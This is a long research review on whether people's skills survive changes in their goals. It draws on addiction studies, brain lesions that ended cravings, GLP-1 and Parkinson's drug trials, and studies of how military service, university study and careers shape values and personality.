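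Over the four weeks, the rats worked faster at the puzzles and took more cocaine. Of the 15 that completed all the tests, five met at least two of three criteria for addiction-like behaviour, and these five came to accept stronger electric shocks to get the drug. Their faster work shows greater motivation, not greater skill. To find out whether cocaine had affected the rats' problem-solving, Singer and colleagues would have needed to compare their accuracy with that of rats solving the same puzzles for food.

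### Habit or choice

The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins think that drug seeking begins as a deliberate choice and becomes, with repetition, a habit, meaning a response that a situation sets off directly, without any thought of the result. Robinson and Berridge retell a story by the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was telling a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had lit a cigarette on finishing the apple, as he did after every meal.

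If addiction mostly works like this, people with an addiction may become worse at adjusting their behaviour to any new goal, including staying sober. If Hogarth is right that they still choose deliberately, their planning may be sound, and the problem is how much they value the drug.

The outcome-devaluation test is the usual way to tell habit from choice. An animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive in a different place, by letting the animal eat its fill or pairing the food with something that makes it ill. When the animal returns to the lever, pressing no longer produces food, so it can't learn anything from the result. If it presses less than before, it must be taking into account what the lever used to produce. If it presses just as much, researchers count the behaviour as a habit.

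An animal might keep pressing for other reasons. Balleine's rats kept pressing until they had tried the food on a full stomach. Robinson and Berridge add that intense "wanting" could also cause this.

In four experiments that Hogarth reviews, rats learned to work for a drug and for food in separate sessions. Devaluing the food made them work less for it, but devaluing the drug did not change how much they worked for the drug, as the habit theory predicts. *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats* (2023) also supports the theory by linking inflexible habits to continued cocaine use despite shocks.

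However, rats that can choose between two levers in the same session usually adjust when one of the two rewards loses its value. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* (2016) reports that rats adjusted normally even after receiving cocaine. Most people can also choose among many rewards each day, so Hogarth doubts that habits from single-lever experiments explain much human addiction.

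Singer's team found that 12 rats that solved puzzles for food worked less once they were full. The researchers never devalued the cocaine, so they couldn't check whether drug seeking would fall in the same way. Everitt and Robbins expect the dorsolateral striatum to take over control of drug seeking as the seeking becomes habitual, but blocking dopamine there did not reduce the rats' efforts. Their efforts did fall when the team blocked dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which researchers associate with deliberate seeking.

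The human evidence is mixed. Hogarth counted 11 devaluation tests with smokers, drinkers and other drug users, and eight did not support the habit theory. In a 2016 study of people addicted to cocaine, Karen Ersche and colleagues found support for the theory in one task but not in another. In the first, participants learned which responses earned pictures worth money, and the cocaine users adjusted less than the other participants when some pictures became worthless. In the second, participants learned to avoid shocks to either wrist, and the cocaine users adjusted as well as the others when the experimenters disconnected one wrist.

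Hogarth noticed that in all three tests that supported the habit theory, the people who adjusted poorly had also learned the task less well. They were worse at remembering which response went with which picture, and people can't respond sensibly to a change in rules they don't know. He suspects they had lost interest or had general difficulties with thinking.

This explanation may support the view that they could still choose, but it doesn't show that their skills were intact. Someone who has trouble learning a simple picture game might also have trouble learning a new job. Hogarth's tally is also more convincing about tobacco than about harder drugs, because five of the eight negative results came from smokers.

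Researchers still disagree about the roles of habit and compulsion in addiction. In *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (2024), the psychiatrist Andreas Heinz and his colleagues doubted that a shift towards habit leads to compulsion. They also questioned Hogarth's sharp division between habit and choice, because the brain areas involved overlap. Ersche (2024) replied in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* that Heinz and his colleagues had overlooked similarities between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) continued the argument in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*, without a new experiment.

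In the 2026 study by Musial and colleagues, the virtual bar increased reliance on cached values no more in heavy drinkers than in light drinkers. This is weak evidence against the idea that heavy drinking makes people's choices around alcohol more automatic, although many of the heavy drinkers may not have been addicted.

### Why skills decline

Suppose a surgeon becomes addicted to opioids and her patients start to do worse. Her goals may have changed, so that she cares more about the next dose than about the operation. There are also explanations unrelated to her goals. The drug may have impaired her attention, or she may have missed so much work that she is out of practice.

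| Possible cause | What should restore her performance | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New goal | A strong enough reason to operate well | Surgeons offered the same incentive |
| Effect of the drug on the brain | Time without the drug | Patients who take opioids for pain without becoming addicted |
| Missed practice | Retraining | Surgeons who took equally long leave for another reason |

Pain patients are a good comparison because they take a similar drug without acquiring the new goal. According to Robinson and Berridge, fewer than 4 percent of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problems with drug use. If pain patients did as badly on attention tests as addicted people on the same dose, the drug would be enough to explain the low scores. It would also help to study people whose craving vanished overnight, as has happened after some brain injuries.

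Most research on recovery has measured general mental abilities. In 2013, Stavro and colleagues combined 62 studies of people with alcohol problems, covering 12 abilities such as memory, attention and problem-solving. People were moderately impaired in 11 of the 12 during the first month without alcohol, and in 10 between two months and a year. After more than a year, the remaining impairments were small.

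A slow recovery like this suggests that alcohol's effects on the brain matter more than goals do. Someone who has sincerely decided to stop drinking has already changed their goals, yet their memory may take a year to improve. But the studies mostly compared different people at different stages of recovery. Those who stay sober for a year may have had better memories to begin with, which would have helped them stay sober.

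Recovery in the brain doesn't guarantee better performance either. Volkow and colleagues (2001) scanned five former methamphetamine users twice, the second time after at least a year without the drug. One marker of healthy dopamine cells had risen by 16 to 19 percent, but the users' scores on tests of movement and memory had not improved significantly. With only five people, the researchers could easily have missed a real improvement.

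### Doctors who went back to work

Doctors are among the few people with addictions whose careers researchers have followed closely. In the United States, state physician health programmes arrange their treatment and then monitor them, usually for five years. McLellan, Skipper and colleagues examined the records of 904 doctors who entered 16 of these programmes between 1995 and 2001 (*Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians*, 2008). The doctors had misused alcohol or drugs for an average of five years. Those who made good progress could return to supervised work about six months after treatment began.

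Of the 802 doctors whose outcomes were known, 631 (79 percent) were licensed and working five years later, including 42 who no longer treated patients. Another 87 had lost their licences, 28 had retired or left voluntarily, and 30 had died. Among the 647 who completed the programme or had their monitoring extended, 81 percent never tested positive for alcohol or drugs, over an average of 94 tests each. The records include one case of harm to a patient, from overprescribing.

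These results would be hard to explain if addiction usually destroyed medical skill permanently. Most of the doctors were soon able to use their years of training again. They also spent fairly little time away from practice, which makes lasting damage from missed work less likely.

But a licence is a crude measure of skill. A surgeon could keep one even if slightly more of their patients died than before, and McLellan and colleagues did not compare patients' results before, during and after the addiction. Some doctors lost their licences because they relapsed or refused monitoring, so we can't treat the loss of a licence as evidence of lost skill either.

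The doctors were also an unusual group. All of them entered the programmes under formal or informal pressure, and most stood to lose a well-paid career. Few other people with addictions receive such long and expensive support. The researchers chose the 16 programmes because they had good electronic records, and these may also have been the best run. Another 102 doctors moved away and dropped out of the study. If none of them was still working, the success rate would fall from 79 to 70 percent, but 78 had transferred to other programmes and were generally doing well when they left.

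Critics have more serious doubts. Lawson, a doctor at Georgetown University Law Center, complained in a letter to a medical journal that articles on these programmes typically paint "an overly rosy picture". The Conversation's *Do programs to help doctors with substance abuse treat them fairly* describes a lawsuit alleging that Michigan's programme forced health workers into treatment when they had no real substance problem. The article's writer was an expert witness in the case, so not a neutral observer. If doctors were also wrongly forced into treatment in the programmes McLellan's team studied, some of those counted as successes had no addiction to recover from.

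The pressure on the doctors gave them a strong reason to work well whether or not they still craved the drug, and a test for lost skill needs that kind of incentive. Most of them met the demands of the job under that pressure, so much of what their colleagues had seen as failing ability was probably intoxication, withdrawal or neglect.

### Skills from the drug trade

Some people also learn skills while using or selling drugs, and may be able to use those skills afterwards. In *Drug Dealing and Legitimate Self-Employment*, Fairlie (2002) used a national survey in which young Americans reported in 1980 how often they had sold drugs in the past year. He defined dealers as men who had sold drugs at least six times in that year, and followed their legal work from 1981 to 1996. After adjusting for age, race, education and other characteristics, he found that the former dealers were 11 to 21 percent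 more likely than other men to be self-employed. The higher figure is for those who had sold drugs more than 50 times.

In an average year, 8.7 percent of the former dealers who had jobs were self-employed, compared with 6.8 percent of the other men, a difference of only 1.9 percentage points. Many worked in construction or repairs. Fairlie checked whether the former dealers had turned to self-employment because a prison record put off employers, or had used drug profits to start businesses, but neither explained the result.

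Fairlie treats dealing as a sign of traits that the men already had, such as a tolerance for risk, a talent for business and a dislike of having a boss. He doesn't think it taught them to run a business. The pattern among the dealers fits his view. Those who had made no money from crime were no more likely to become self-employed than men who had never dealt, while those who sold drugs at least as often as they used them were especially likely to. Heavier users may have sold drugs mainly to get their own supply.

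On either reading, the same abilities seem to have been useful in both an illegal trade and a legal one. The self-employed former dealers earned about as much as other self-employed men, so they were apparently no worse at working for themselves. But they may have wanted money and independence all along, and changed only how they got them. The dealers were also not necessarily addicted, although almost 88 percent of them had used drugs more than 50 times that year.

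People who recover and become peer supporters have changed their goals more clearly. They use what they know about getting and hiding drugs to help others stop. In a trial at clinics in Boston, Bernstein and colleagues (2005) enrolled 1,175 people who used cocaine or heroin. Half had a short conversation with a peer in recovery, and the others received only written advice. Six months later, 40 percent of the heroin users who had spoken to a peer had stopped using heroin, compared with 31 percent of the others. For cocaine, the figures were 22 and 17 percent.

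The trial shows that these peers could do useful work, but a nurse with no history of addiction might have done just as well. The peers had also trained in a counselling method, so the benefit may have come from the training. Eddie and colleagues (2019) reviewed studies of peer support and found promising results overall, but noted that few studies could separate the peers' contribution from other help people received.

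Interviewing may make better use of what former users know. Hanson and colleagues had former heroin addicts conduct the interviews for their study of 124 men. Someone who has bought heroin every day for years probably knows which questions to ask and can tell when a story about where the money came from is implausible.

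## Cravings removed or created by brain injury and medicine

Recovery from addiction usually takes months or years, and people's health, company and daily routine change during that time. A stroke can end a craving within a day, and a medicine can weaken or create one without the patient deciding anything. These patients receive no new training, so a change in their skills would have fewer explanations besides the change in motive than it would in a convert or defector. Unfortunately, doctors have mostly asked these patients about their cravings and seldom tested their skills.

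### Smokers who lost the urge

A 38-year-old man who smoked 40 cigarettes a day had a stroke, and the next day he told doctors that his "body forgot the urge to smoke", according to Scientific American. The stroke had damaged his insula, a brain region that helps people feel the state of their bodies. His case prompted Naqvi and colleagues (2007) to compare 19 smokers who had insula damage with 50 whose brain damage was elsewhere.

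The researchers counted an addiction as disrupted if the smoker quit within a day of the injury, found it easy, never started again and felt no urge to smoke afterwards. Twelve of the 19 smokers with insula damage met all four conditions, compared with four of the 50 without it. Those with insula damage were also more likely to quit at all (13 of 19, compared with 19 of 50), but after the researchers allowed for the size of the injuries, that difference could have been due to chance. Insula damage therefore seems to affect the craving more than the decision to quit.

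The patients who lost their addiction after insula damage had apparently not lost interest in everything, since none reported eating less or enjoying food less. But Naqvi's team asked only about food, relied on patients' memories of quitting, and did not compare their memory, planning or work. A later study, described in *The insula in nicotine use disorder*, removes some of the doubt about the craving itself. It followed 156 smokers after a stroke, and those with insula damage had higher odds of staying off cigarettes for three months and reported fewer cravings.

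Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues (2022), in *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit*, provide the best evidence on skill. They studied 129 smokers with brain injuries, about half of them from the same Iowa research as Naqvi's patients. By the same four conditions, 34 had lost their addiction, while 69 had gone on smoking. Many of the injuries that ended an addiction had missed the insula. Joutsa and colleagues used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which regions are normally active together with each injured area. The injuries that ended addictions were in different parts of a common circuit, which includes the insula and parts of the frontal lobes.

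Fifty-seven of these patients took psychological tests after the injury. Those who had lost their addiction and those who still smoked did not differ significantly in IQ, working memory, verbal comprehension or executive function, which includes planning and self-control. The comparison is useful because both groups had brain damage but only one had lost the craving.

The result slightly favours the swappable-goal view, but the study could have missed a large difference. Even if the 57 had split evenly between the two groups, it would have needed a gap of about 11 IQ points to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The comparison included no test scores from before the patients' injuries, and Joutsa and colleagues did not assess how well the patients managed daily life.

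The urge to smoke also isn't quite a terminal goal, as the flight attendants showed. A defender of the co-formation view would expect someone who lost the urge to get worse at skills they had learned in order to smoke, such as rolling a cigarette in the wind, but would have no reason to expect their IQ to fall. The tests are evidence only against the stronger claim that losing a powerful motive weakens thinking in general.

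Some injuries also remove more than a craving. *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage* lists the case of a person who had used alcohol, cocaine, opiates and other drugs for over ten years. After a methadone overdose damaged the globus pallidus, a structure deep in the brain, the person no longer got any pleasure from drugs. If a patient like this did badly at work, the injury could be the cause whether or not losing the craving played a part.

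### Weekly injections that reduce drinking

Randomised trials avoid some of these difficulties because researchers assign the treatment at random. The relevant drugs imitate the gut hormone GLP-1, and doctors already prescribe them for diabetes and obesity. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* explains that researchers became interested after some patients unexpectedly reported caring less about alcohol.

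In the first trial, 127 people with alcohol use disorder received either 2 mg of exenatide or a placebo every week for 26 weeks, and only 58 completed it, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. Exenatide did not reduce heavy drinking overall, although it seemed to help people with obesity.

Semaglutide, a newer drug of the same kind, has done better in two trials. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) tested low doses in people who were not trying to drink less (*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*). Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) tested a higher dose in people who wanted treatment, and offered everyone up to ten sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*).

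| | Hendershot and colleagues | Klausen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 48 adults not seeking treatment | 108 adults with obesity who were seeking treatment |
| **Weekly dose** | 0.25 mg, then 0.5 mg, with up to 1 mg in the last week | Raised in steps to 2.4 mg |
| **Length** | 9 weeks | 26 weeks |
| **Craving** | Fell more than with placebo | Fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale, compared with 6.1 with placebo |
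| **Drinking** | Fewer drinks on drinking days, but no fewer drinking days | About 12 fewer heavy drinking days a month, compared with 8 with placebo |
| **Memory, planning or work** | No results reported | No results reported |

Klausen's patients already wanted to drink less, so semaglutide weakened a desire that conflicted with their goals, as it might for Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Hendershot's participants hadn't decided to drink less, but the drug seems to have reduced their desire anyway. That is a little closer to a change of goal, though someone who isn't seeking treatment may still have mixed feelings about drinking.

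Hendershot and colleagues included one test that bears on self-control. In a laboratory session, participants could earn money by delaying their first drink for up to 50 minutes. Semaglutide did not change how long they waited, but it reduced the amount consumed by those who drank. The reduction was medium to large, although only 25 people provided complete data for it. Apparently the drug made people want less alcohol without making them better at resisting it. This one task can't show whether other abilities changed.

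Semaglutide may also have reduced drinking for reasons other than a weaker motive to drink. In the 2026 trial, 57 percent of people taking it reported nausea, compared with 7 percent on the placebo. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is an unlikely explanation, because it mostly passed while the effect on drinking continued. Many participants may also have guessed their treatment from their weight, since people lost an average of 11.2 kg on semaglutide and 2.2 kg on the placebo. A blood test for recent drinking supported participants' reports of their drinking, but no such test exists for craving.

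These trials favour neither view on whether skills can be separated from goals. The lack of data on work is frustrating because 79 of Klausen's 108 patients had jobs when they enrolled, so the researchers could have asked the patients or their employers about it. They measured quality of life instead. Patients taking semaglutide rated their psychological health slightly better than the placebo group did, but not their overall quality of life. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists a completed trial of semaglutide tablets in 135 adults, with craving, drinking and brain responses to alcohol cues as its main outcomes.

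Even if a future trial found that patients worked better, the improvement might come entirely from drinking less. Researchers could partly separate the effects of drinking and craving by comparing people who still craved alcohol with people who didn't, where both groups had cut their drinking by the same amount. If the two groups did equally well at their jobs, craving itself would seem to matter little to their skills.

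### Medicines that create new compulsions

Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that produce dopamine, which makes movement slow and stiff. Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine, help patients move, but they may also overstimulate reward circuits that the disease has damaged less. Some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, and doctors call these behaviours impulse control disorders.

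The largest survey, led by Daniel Weintraub, covered 3,090 patients. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* explains that the researchers chose patients at random from those visiting specialist clinics in the United States and Canada, and interviewed them about four behaviours. A drug manufacturer supported the study. MDedge reported these results from a conference:

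| Current problem | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

A survey at a single time can't show that the medicine came before the compulsion, so Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*. Among patients with no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 52 percent of those who had ever taken an agonist developed a disorder within five years, compared with 12 percent of those who never had. The 12 percent figure is imprecise because few patients had gone without agonists. But the risk rose with the dose and length of treatment, and the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped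 taking the drug. This pattern is hard to explain unless the medicine was creating the motive.

These rates are higher than Weintraub's partly because they include everyone who had a problem at any time in five years. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* describes another large study in which 26.5 to 29.3 percent of patients were affected at any one time.

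Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, found that 54 percent of 78 patients with compulsions still had an impulse control disorder after about four years of ordinary care. This is compatible with Corvol's finding about withdrawal, because doctors considered stopping the agonist for only about a fifth of these patients.

A gambling compulsion can wipe out someone's savings and end their marriage, so it governs more of a person's life than a craving for cigarettes usually does. But patients don't always endorse the new desire. *True vignettes* describes a woman who, while taking an agonist, bought several vacuum cleaners and looked at more whenever she visited a department store. She found her own interest bizarre, so her case looks like "wanting" without a new terminal goal.

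### What patients with compulsions can still do

Researchers have tested these patients' abilities more thoroughly than those of the smokers or drinkers. *Impulse Control Disorder in Parkinson's Disease* (Martini, Dal Lago and colleagues, 2018) combined 25 studies of 625 medicated patients with an impulse control disorder and 938 without. The tests covered memory, attention, language and several kinds of reasoning, but the groups differed reliably in only two areas. Patients with a disorder were worse at making decisions about rewards, by 0.42 standard deviations, and at set-shifting (switching between tasks or rules), by 0.49.

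Set-shifting means switching from one rule to another, such as from sorting cards by colour to sorting them by shape. A difference of 0.49 standard deviations would put the average patient with a disorder at about the 31st percentile of patients without one.

This looks like evidence for the co-formation view, since people with a new motive did worse at some tasks. However, they may have been worse at those tasks before the motive appeared. Some research suggests that people with certain frontal lobe problems are more likely to develop a compulsion when they take these drugs. Patients with a disorder were also more depressed and anxious, which could have affected their scores.

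The result for decisions about rewards is particularly hard to interpret, because someone who has come to care more about winning may choose differently in a gambling game even if they judge the odds as well as before. The studies also disagree. In *Behavioral and Neuroanatomical Account of Impulsivity in Parkinson's Disease*, 15 patients with a disorder made less risky choices in such a game than 22 patients without one, and the two groups performed similarly on the other behavioural tasks.

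Planning has received less attention. *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders* describes research in which patients with any of the four main compulsions were worse at spatial planning. It also reports that compulsive gamblers and shoppers learned faster from gains, so the medicine may change how people learn as well as what they want. If so, the medicine would be a poor test of what a new goal does by itself.

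Compulsions don't seem to speed up mental decline over several years. Wirth and colleagues found decline in 19 percent of the patients who had a compulsion at the start and 37 percent of those who did not. Patients who develop compulsions may decline more slowly because they tend to have become ill younger, and the compulsion itself probably didn't protect them.

Tests of everyday ability are much cruder. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, report that affected patients have more trouble with daily life than other patients whose movement is equally impaired. But a man who has gambled away his rent may struggle without having lost any skill. None of this research compared an accountant's or a surgeon's work before and after the compulsion began.

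These results slightly favor the view that separability is a matter of degree over the other two, because most measured abilities survived while flexibility was somewhat worse. The support is weak, since patients were rarely tested before they took the drug. Researchers could get stronger evidence by testing set-shifting before treatment, once a compulsion appears, and again after the drug is withdrawn. If scores fell when the compulsion appeared and recovered when it faded, while other patients on the same dose showed no change, the new motive would be a more likely cause of the decline.

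### When the compulsion uses an old skill

Some patients develop punding, a compulsion to repeat an apparently pointless activity such as sorting objects or taking things apart. *Patterns of Neuropsychological Profile and Cortical Thinning in Parkinson's Disease with Punding* found it in 10 of 186 patients, and in eight of the ten the activity was closely related to a former job or hobby. The medicine may create an urge to do something, while years of practice influence which activity the patient repeats. This gives the co-formation view a little support, because it suggests that old skills can shape new desires. But only ten patients had punding, and they may simply have had the tools for their old hobbies at home.

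It is hard to test whether a skill depends on the compulsion by withdrawing the medicine, because this often brings back the symptoms of Parkinson's. *‘Levodopa Phobia’* describes a 65-year-old teacher who made jewellery as a hobby and began to binge-eat and shop compulsively on the agonist pramipexole. When she read that the drug could be responsible, she stopped all her dopamine treatment, and her tremor and slowness became much worse. Those symptoms could impair her jewellery-making on their own, so any decline in it would be weak evidence about her motives.

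One painter's case comes closer to testing whether skills survive a change of goals. *Dopamine and the Biology of Creativity* describes a woman who developed Parkinson's at 41 and later took levodopa and a high dose of pramipexole, both dopamine treatments. She began to paint far more, and painting became an addiction. She bought materials compulsively, filled her home with artist friends and eventually needed hospital treatment. Doctors reduced her medication. After her movement problems worsened, surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate her brain, which allowed doctors to reduce the medication further.

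Her creative work remained rich, and she found it calmer and more satisfying than before. If her artistic ability had depended on the compulsion, it should have declined when the compulsion faded, so her case supports the swappable-goal view. The support is weak because she judged the work herself and had presumably wanted to make art before she took the drug. She also turned mainly to sculpture, so it is unclear whether she could still paint as well as she had at the height of her addiction.

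## Does training change what people want?

For the patients, converts and defectors, the change of motive or allegiance came first. The co-formation view also predicts that learning a skill changes what people want. Callard's music student and MacIntyre's young chess player fit this prediction, but they are imaginary examples.

To test whether training changes what people want, researchers have to measure people's values before training or at its start, and then measure them again. It is better still if a lottery decides who gets the training. Comparing trained people with untrained ones isn't enough. Police officers may value obedience more than bakers do because the job taught them to, which psychologists call socialization, or because people who already valued obedience applied to the police, which they call selection.

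### What recruits and students valued at the start

In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues asked people to rate how important values such as authority were as guiding principles in their lives. These ratings probably come closer to terminal goals than most survey answers do.

Researchers followed 39 police recruits in England. In the second week of training, the recruits already valued conformity and power more, and independent thought less, than other Britons of similar age. Nine months later, they had made arrests and worked beside experienced officers, but none of these three values had changed significantly. With so few recruits, the study could reliably detect only shifts of about half a standard deviation or more.

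The same team surveyed 131 psychology students and 65 business students at the start of each year of a three-year degree. From the beginning, the psychology students cared more about other people's welfare and less about power than the business students. Neither group's ratings of these values changed significantly over the next two years. The team also surveyed 107 applicants 8 to 11 months before their courses began. The future business students already rated power 1.29 points higher on a nine-point scale than the future psychology students, so university teaching can't have created the gap.

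Some individual students' values did change. Psychology students who were considering a management career by their third year valued power more than they had in their first year (a standardised effect of 0.32). But their values may have changed before their plans did, and a psychology course is unlikely to have taught them to value power.

Bardi and colleagues found clearer signs of socialization among Polish migrants to Britain, who had changed their country, language, work and friends all at once. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009) also found that the more people's lives had changed, the more their values changed. This suggests that new surroundings affect values more than new skills do. A migrant has fewer places left to act on old values than a recruit who likes to think independently and can still do so at home.

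### Fifteen years of work

Two or three years may be too short for a job to change someone. In *Vocations as a Source of Identity*, Wille and De Fruyt followed 266 Belgian graduates for 15 years. They measured the graduates' Big Five traits just before graduation and at the end of the study, and asked about their jobs a year after graduation and 15 years into their careers. They described each job by how closely it resembled each of six types. "Realistic" jobs involve working with things such as machines, "enterprising" ones involve persuading people, and "conventional" ones involve tasks such as keeping records.

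Personality predicted people's first jobs, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.39, the strongest being between extraversion and enterprising work. First jobs also predicted how personality changed, but more weakly, with standardised effects between 0.14 and 0.22. Most graduates became more agreeable as they got older, but those who started in enterprising or conventional jobs did so less. Those who started in realistic jobs became more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable than the rest.

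Wille and De Fruyt tested 30 combinations of trait and job type and found eight effects of work on traits, when chance alone would produce one or two. They had expected work to strengthen the traits that led people to choose it, but that happened in only one of the eight cases. Woods, Edmonds and colleagues found a similar mismatch among 596 people in Hawaii followed since childhood, and concluded that work had influenced their openness.

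The mismatch makes it less likely that selection explains the results, because the traits that later changed were mostly not the ones that had led people to choose their jobs. But nobody assigned the jobs at random, and jobs differ in pay, hours and colleagues. As with converts, a change in traits doesn't show a change in goals.

Wille and De Fruyt did not test whether people who did well at their work came to care about it more. That question is closer to MacIntyre's example of the chess player and to Iannaccone's idea that know-how makes worship more rewarding. To answer it, researchers would have to measure ability and interest repeatedly and see whether success came before interest. A correlation between the two would not be enough, because people practise what they already enjoy.

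Even then, a pupil with top marks in chemistry might enjoy the praise more than the subject. A good test would be whether she kept reading about chemistry after her last exam.

### Soldiers and conscripts

Armies set out to change people, so military training should be a favourable case for the co-formation view. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) studied young German men when they had to do either military or civilian service. Those who chose the army were already 0.29 standard deviations less agreeable than those who chose civilian service.

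To allow for this, the researchers matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians whose personalities had been similar beforehand. *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) reports that both groups became more agreeable over the next two years, the soldiers by 0.21 standard deviations and the civilians by 0.32. Five years after training, the soldiers were still less agreeable than the civilians.

*Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2015) did not find the same pattern in a German sample with a wider range of schooling. Men who chose the army were again less agreeable to begin with, by 0.33 standard deviations, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they changed. However, with only 129 men, the study had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly half a standard deviation or larger. It could easily have missed one the size of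 Jackson's, which was about 0.11.

*Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, by Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn, began with 1,191 soldiers and 441 civilians. During 18 weeks of basic training, extraversion, conscientiousness, emotional stability and self-esteem rose more among the soldiers than among the civilians. Jackson's team had found a difference only in agreeableness. The Swiss study lost many participants, leaving only 288 in its smallest survey.

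Argentina provides better evidence of cause and effect because it chose conscripts by lottery for most of the twentieth century. Officials drew a number for each combination of the last three digits of men's identity cards, and men with high numbers had to serve unless they were exempt or unfit. *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs* (Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,133 men decades after the draw and estimated the effect of service on those who served only because of their number.

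Service made these men slightly less tolerant, by 5.4 points on a scale where men with low numbers averaged about 74. Its effects on some political beliefs were much larger.

| Belief | Men with low lottery numbers who agreed | Estimated rise from serving |
|---|---|---|
| Coups against elected governments can be justified | About 7% | 18 percentage points |
| People have a right to bear arms | About 16% | 15 percentage points |
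| Military service should be compulsory | About 44% | 17 percentage points |

Only 6 percent of the men who received the survey completed it, but the share of men with high numbers was almost the same among respondents as in the population, so conscripts don't seem to have been more likely than other men to answer.

Ronconi and Ramos-Toro (2023), in *Nation-Building Through Military Service*, surveyed 3,086 men who had faced the same draft lottery. Military service raised national pride and attachment by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move an average man to about the 59th percentile. It had no clear effect on civic values, such as disapproval of tax evasion.

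These results show that an institution can change what people believe and care about for decades, but the skills conscripts learned were probably not the cause. After one to three months of basic training, many conscripts spent the rest of the year painting, cooking, cleaning or repairing trucks. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro also found that conscripts took on the ideology of the government they served under. Men who served under a protectionist government came to favour regulation and men who served under a pro-market one came to dislike it, though both groups presumably learned to march and salute in the same way.

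Ertola Navajas and colleagues found no significant difference between men who served under dictatorship and those who served under democracy, though their study had fewer participants and asked about different beliefs.

### Economics students

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan compiled evidence that economists behave more selfishly than other people. Much of it came from games. Etzioni (2015) describes an experiment by Carter and Irons in which students proposed how to split a sum of money with a partner, who could accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Economics students were much more likely to offer a small share. Frank and colleagues found that economics students were also more likely to refuse to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

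In a game of this kind, two players might each get $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both refuse. If only one refuses, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing.

Frank and colleagues recognised that selfish people might be more likely to choose economics. Bardi and colleagues cite a study of students in Israel by Gandal and others (2005) that suggests this. Economics students cared more about their own success and status than other students did, but those finishing their first degree cared no more about these things than those starting it. The study compared different students at each stage, so it could have missed a real change.

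The study of business students in England is more informative because the researchers followed the same people over time. The students' concern for power did not rise significantly. However, they were studying business rather than economics, and with only 65 students the researchers could have missed a modest increase.

Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, objected that games and questionnaires are a poor guide to how people behave in real life. In their reply, *Do Economists Make Bad Citizens?* (1996), Frank and colleagues accepted that field experiments and classroom surveys were ambiguous. But they maintained that economics teaches students to see others as mainly self-interested and so to expect them not to cooperate, and that people who expect this nearly always refuse to cooperate themselves.

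If that is how economics affects students, their goals may not have changed at all. Suppose a student wants both players to end up with the same amount. She should cooperate if she expects her partner to cooperate, and refuse if she expects her partner to refuse. A course that made her more suspicious would change her choice even though she still wanted an equal result. In the formula for a planner, her training would have changed *P*, her model of the world, but not *U*, her goal.

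### Engineers among violent Islamists

Muhammad Atta, one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001, and Khalid Sheikh Muhammad, who led the planning of the attacks, were both engineers. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog report that engineers are three to four times as common among violent Islamists as among university students in Islamic countries. Carnegie's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009), which summarises Hertog's findings, puts engineers at about 44 percent of the violent Islamists whose subject of study was known.

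Gambetta and Hertog explain this by a combination of frustrated careers and a shared mindset. The career explanation depends on relative deprivation, or having less than one had reason to expect. A man who worked hard for a prestigious degree and then can't find a suitable job may be angrier than someone who never expected one. But *Engineers of Jihad*, an early version of their work, also found that engineers were overrepresented in violent Islamist groups in the West, where poor job prospects in the Islamic world are a less obvious explanation.

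The second explanation is that engineers are more likely to dislike ambiguity and to believe that a society can run like clockwork. According to a summary in The Independent, American engineers were seven times more likely to be right-wing and religious. Engineers in 16 other countries were not, although those who had one of these traits were more likely to have the other. The evidence on engineers' dislike of ambiguity is "piecemeal", according to the same summary.

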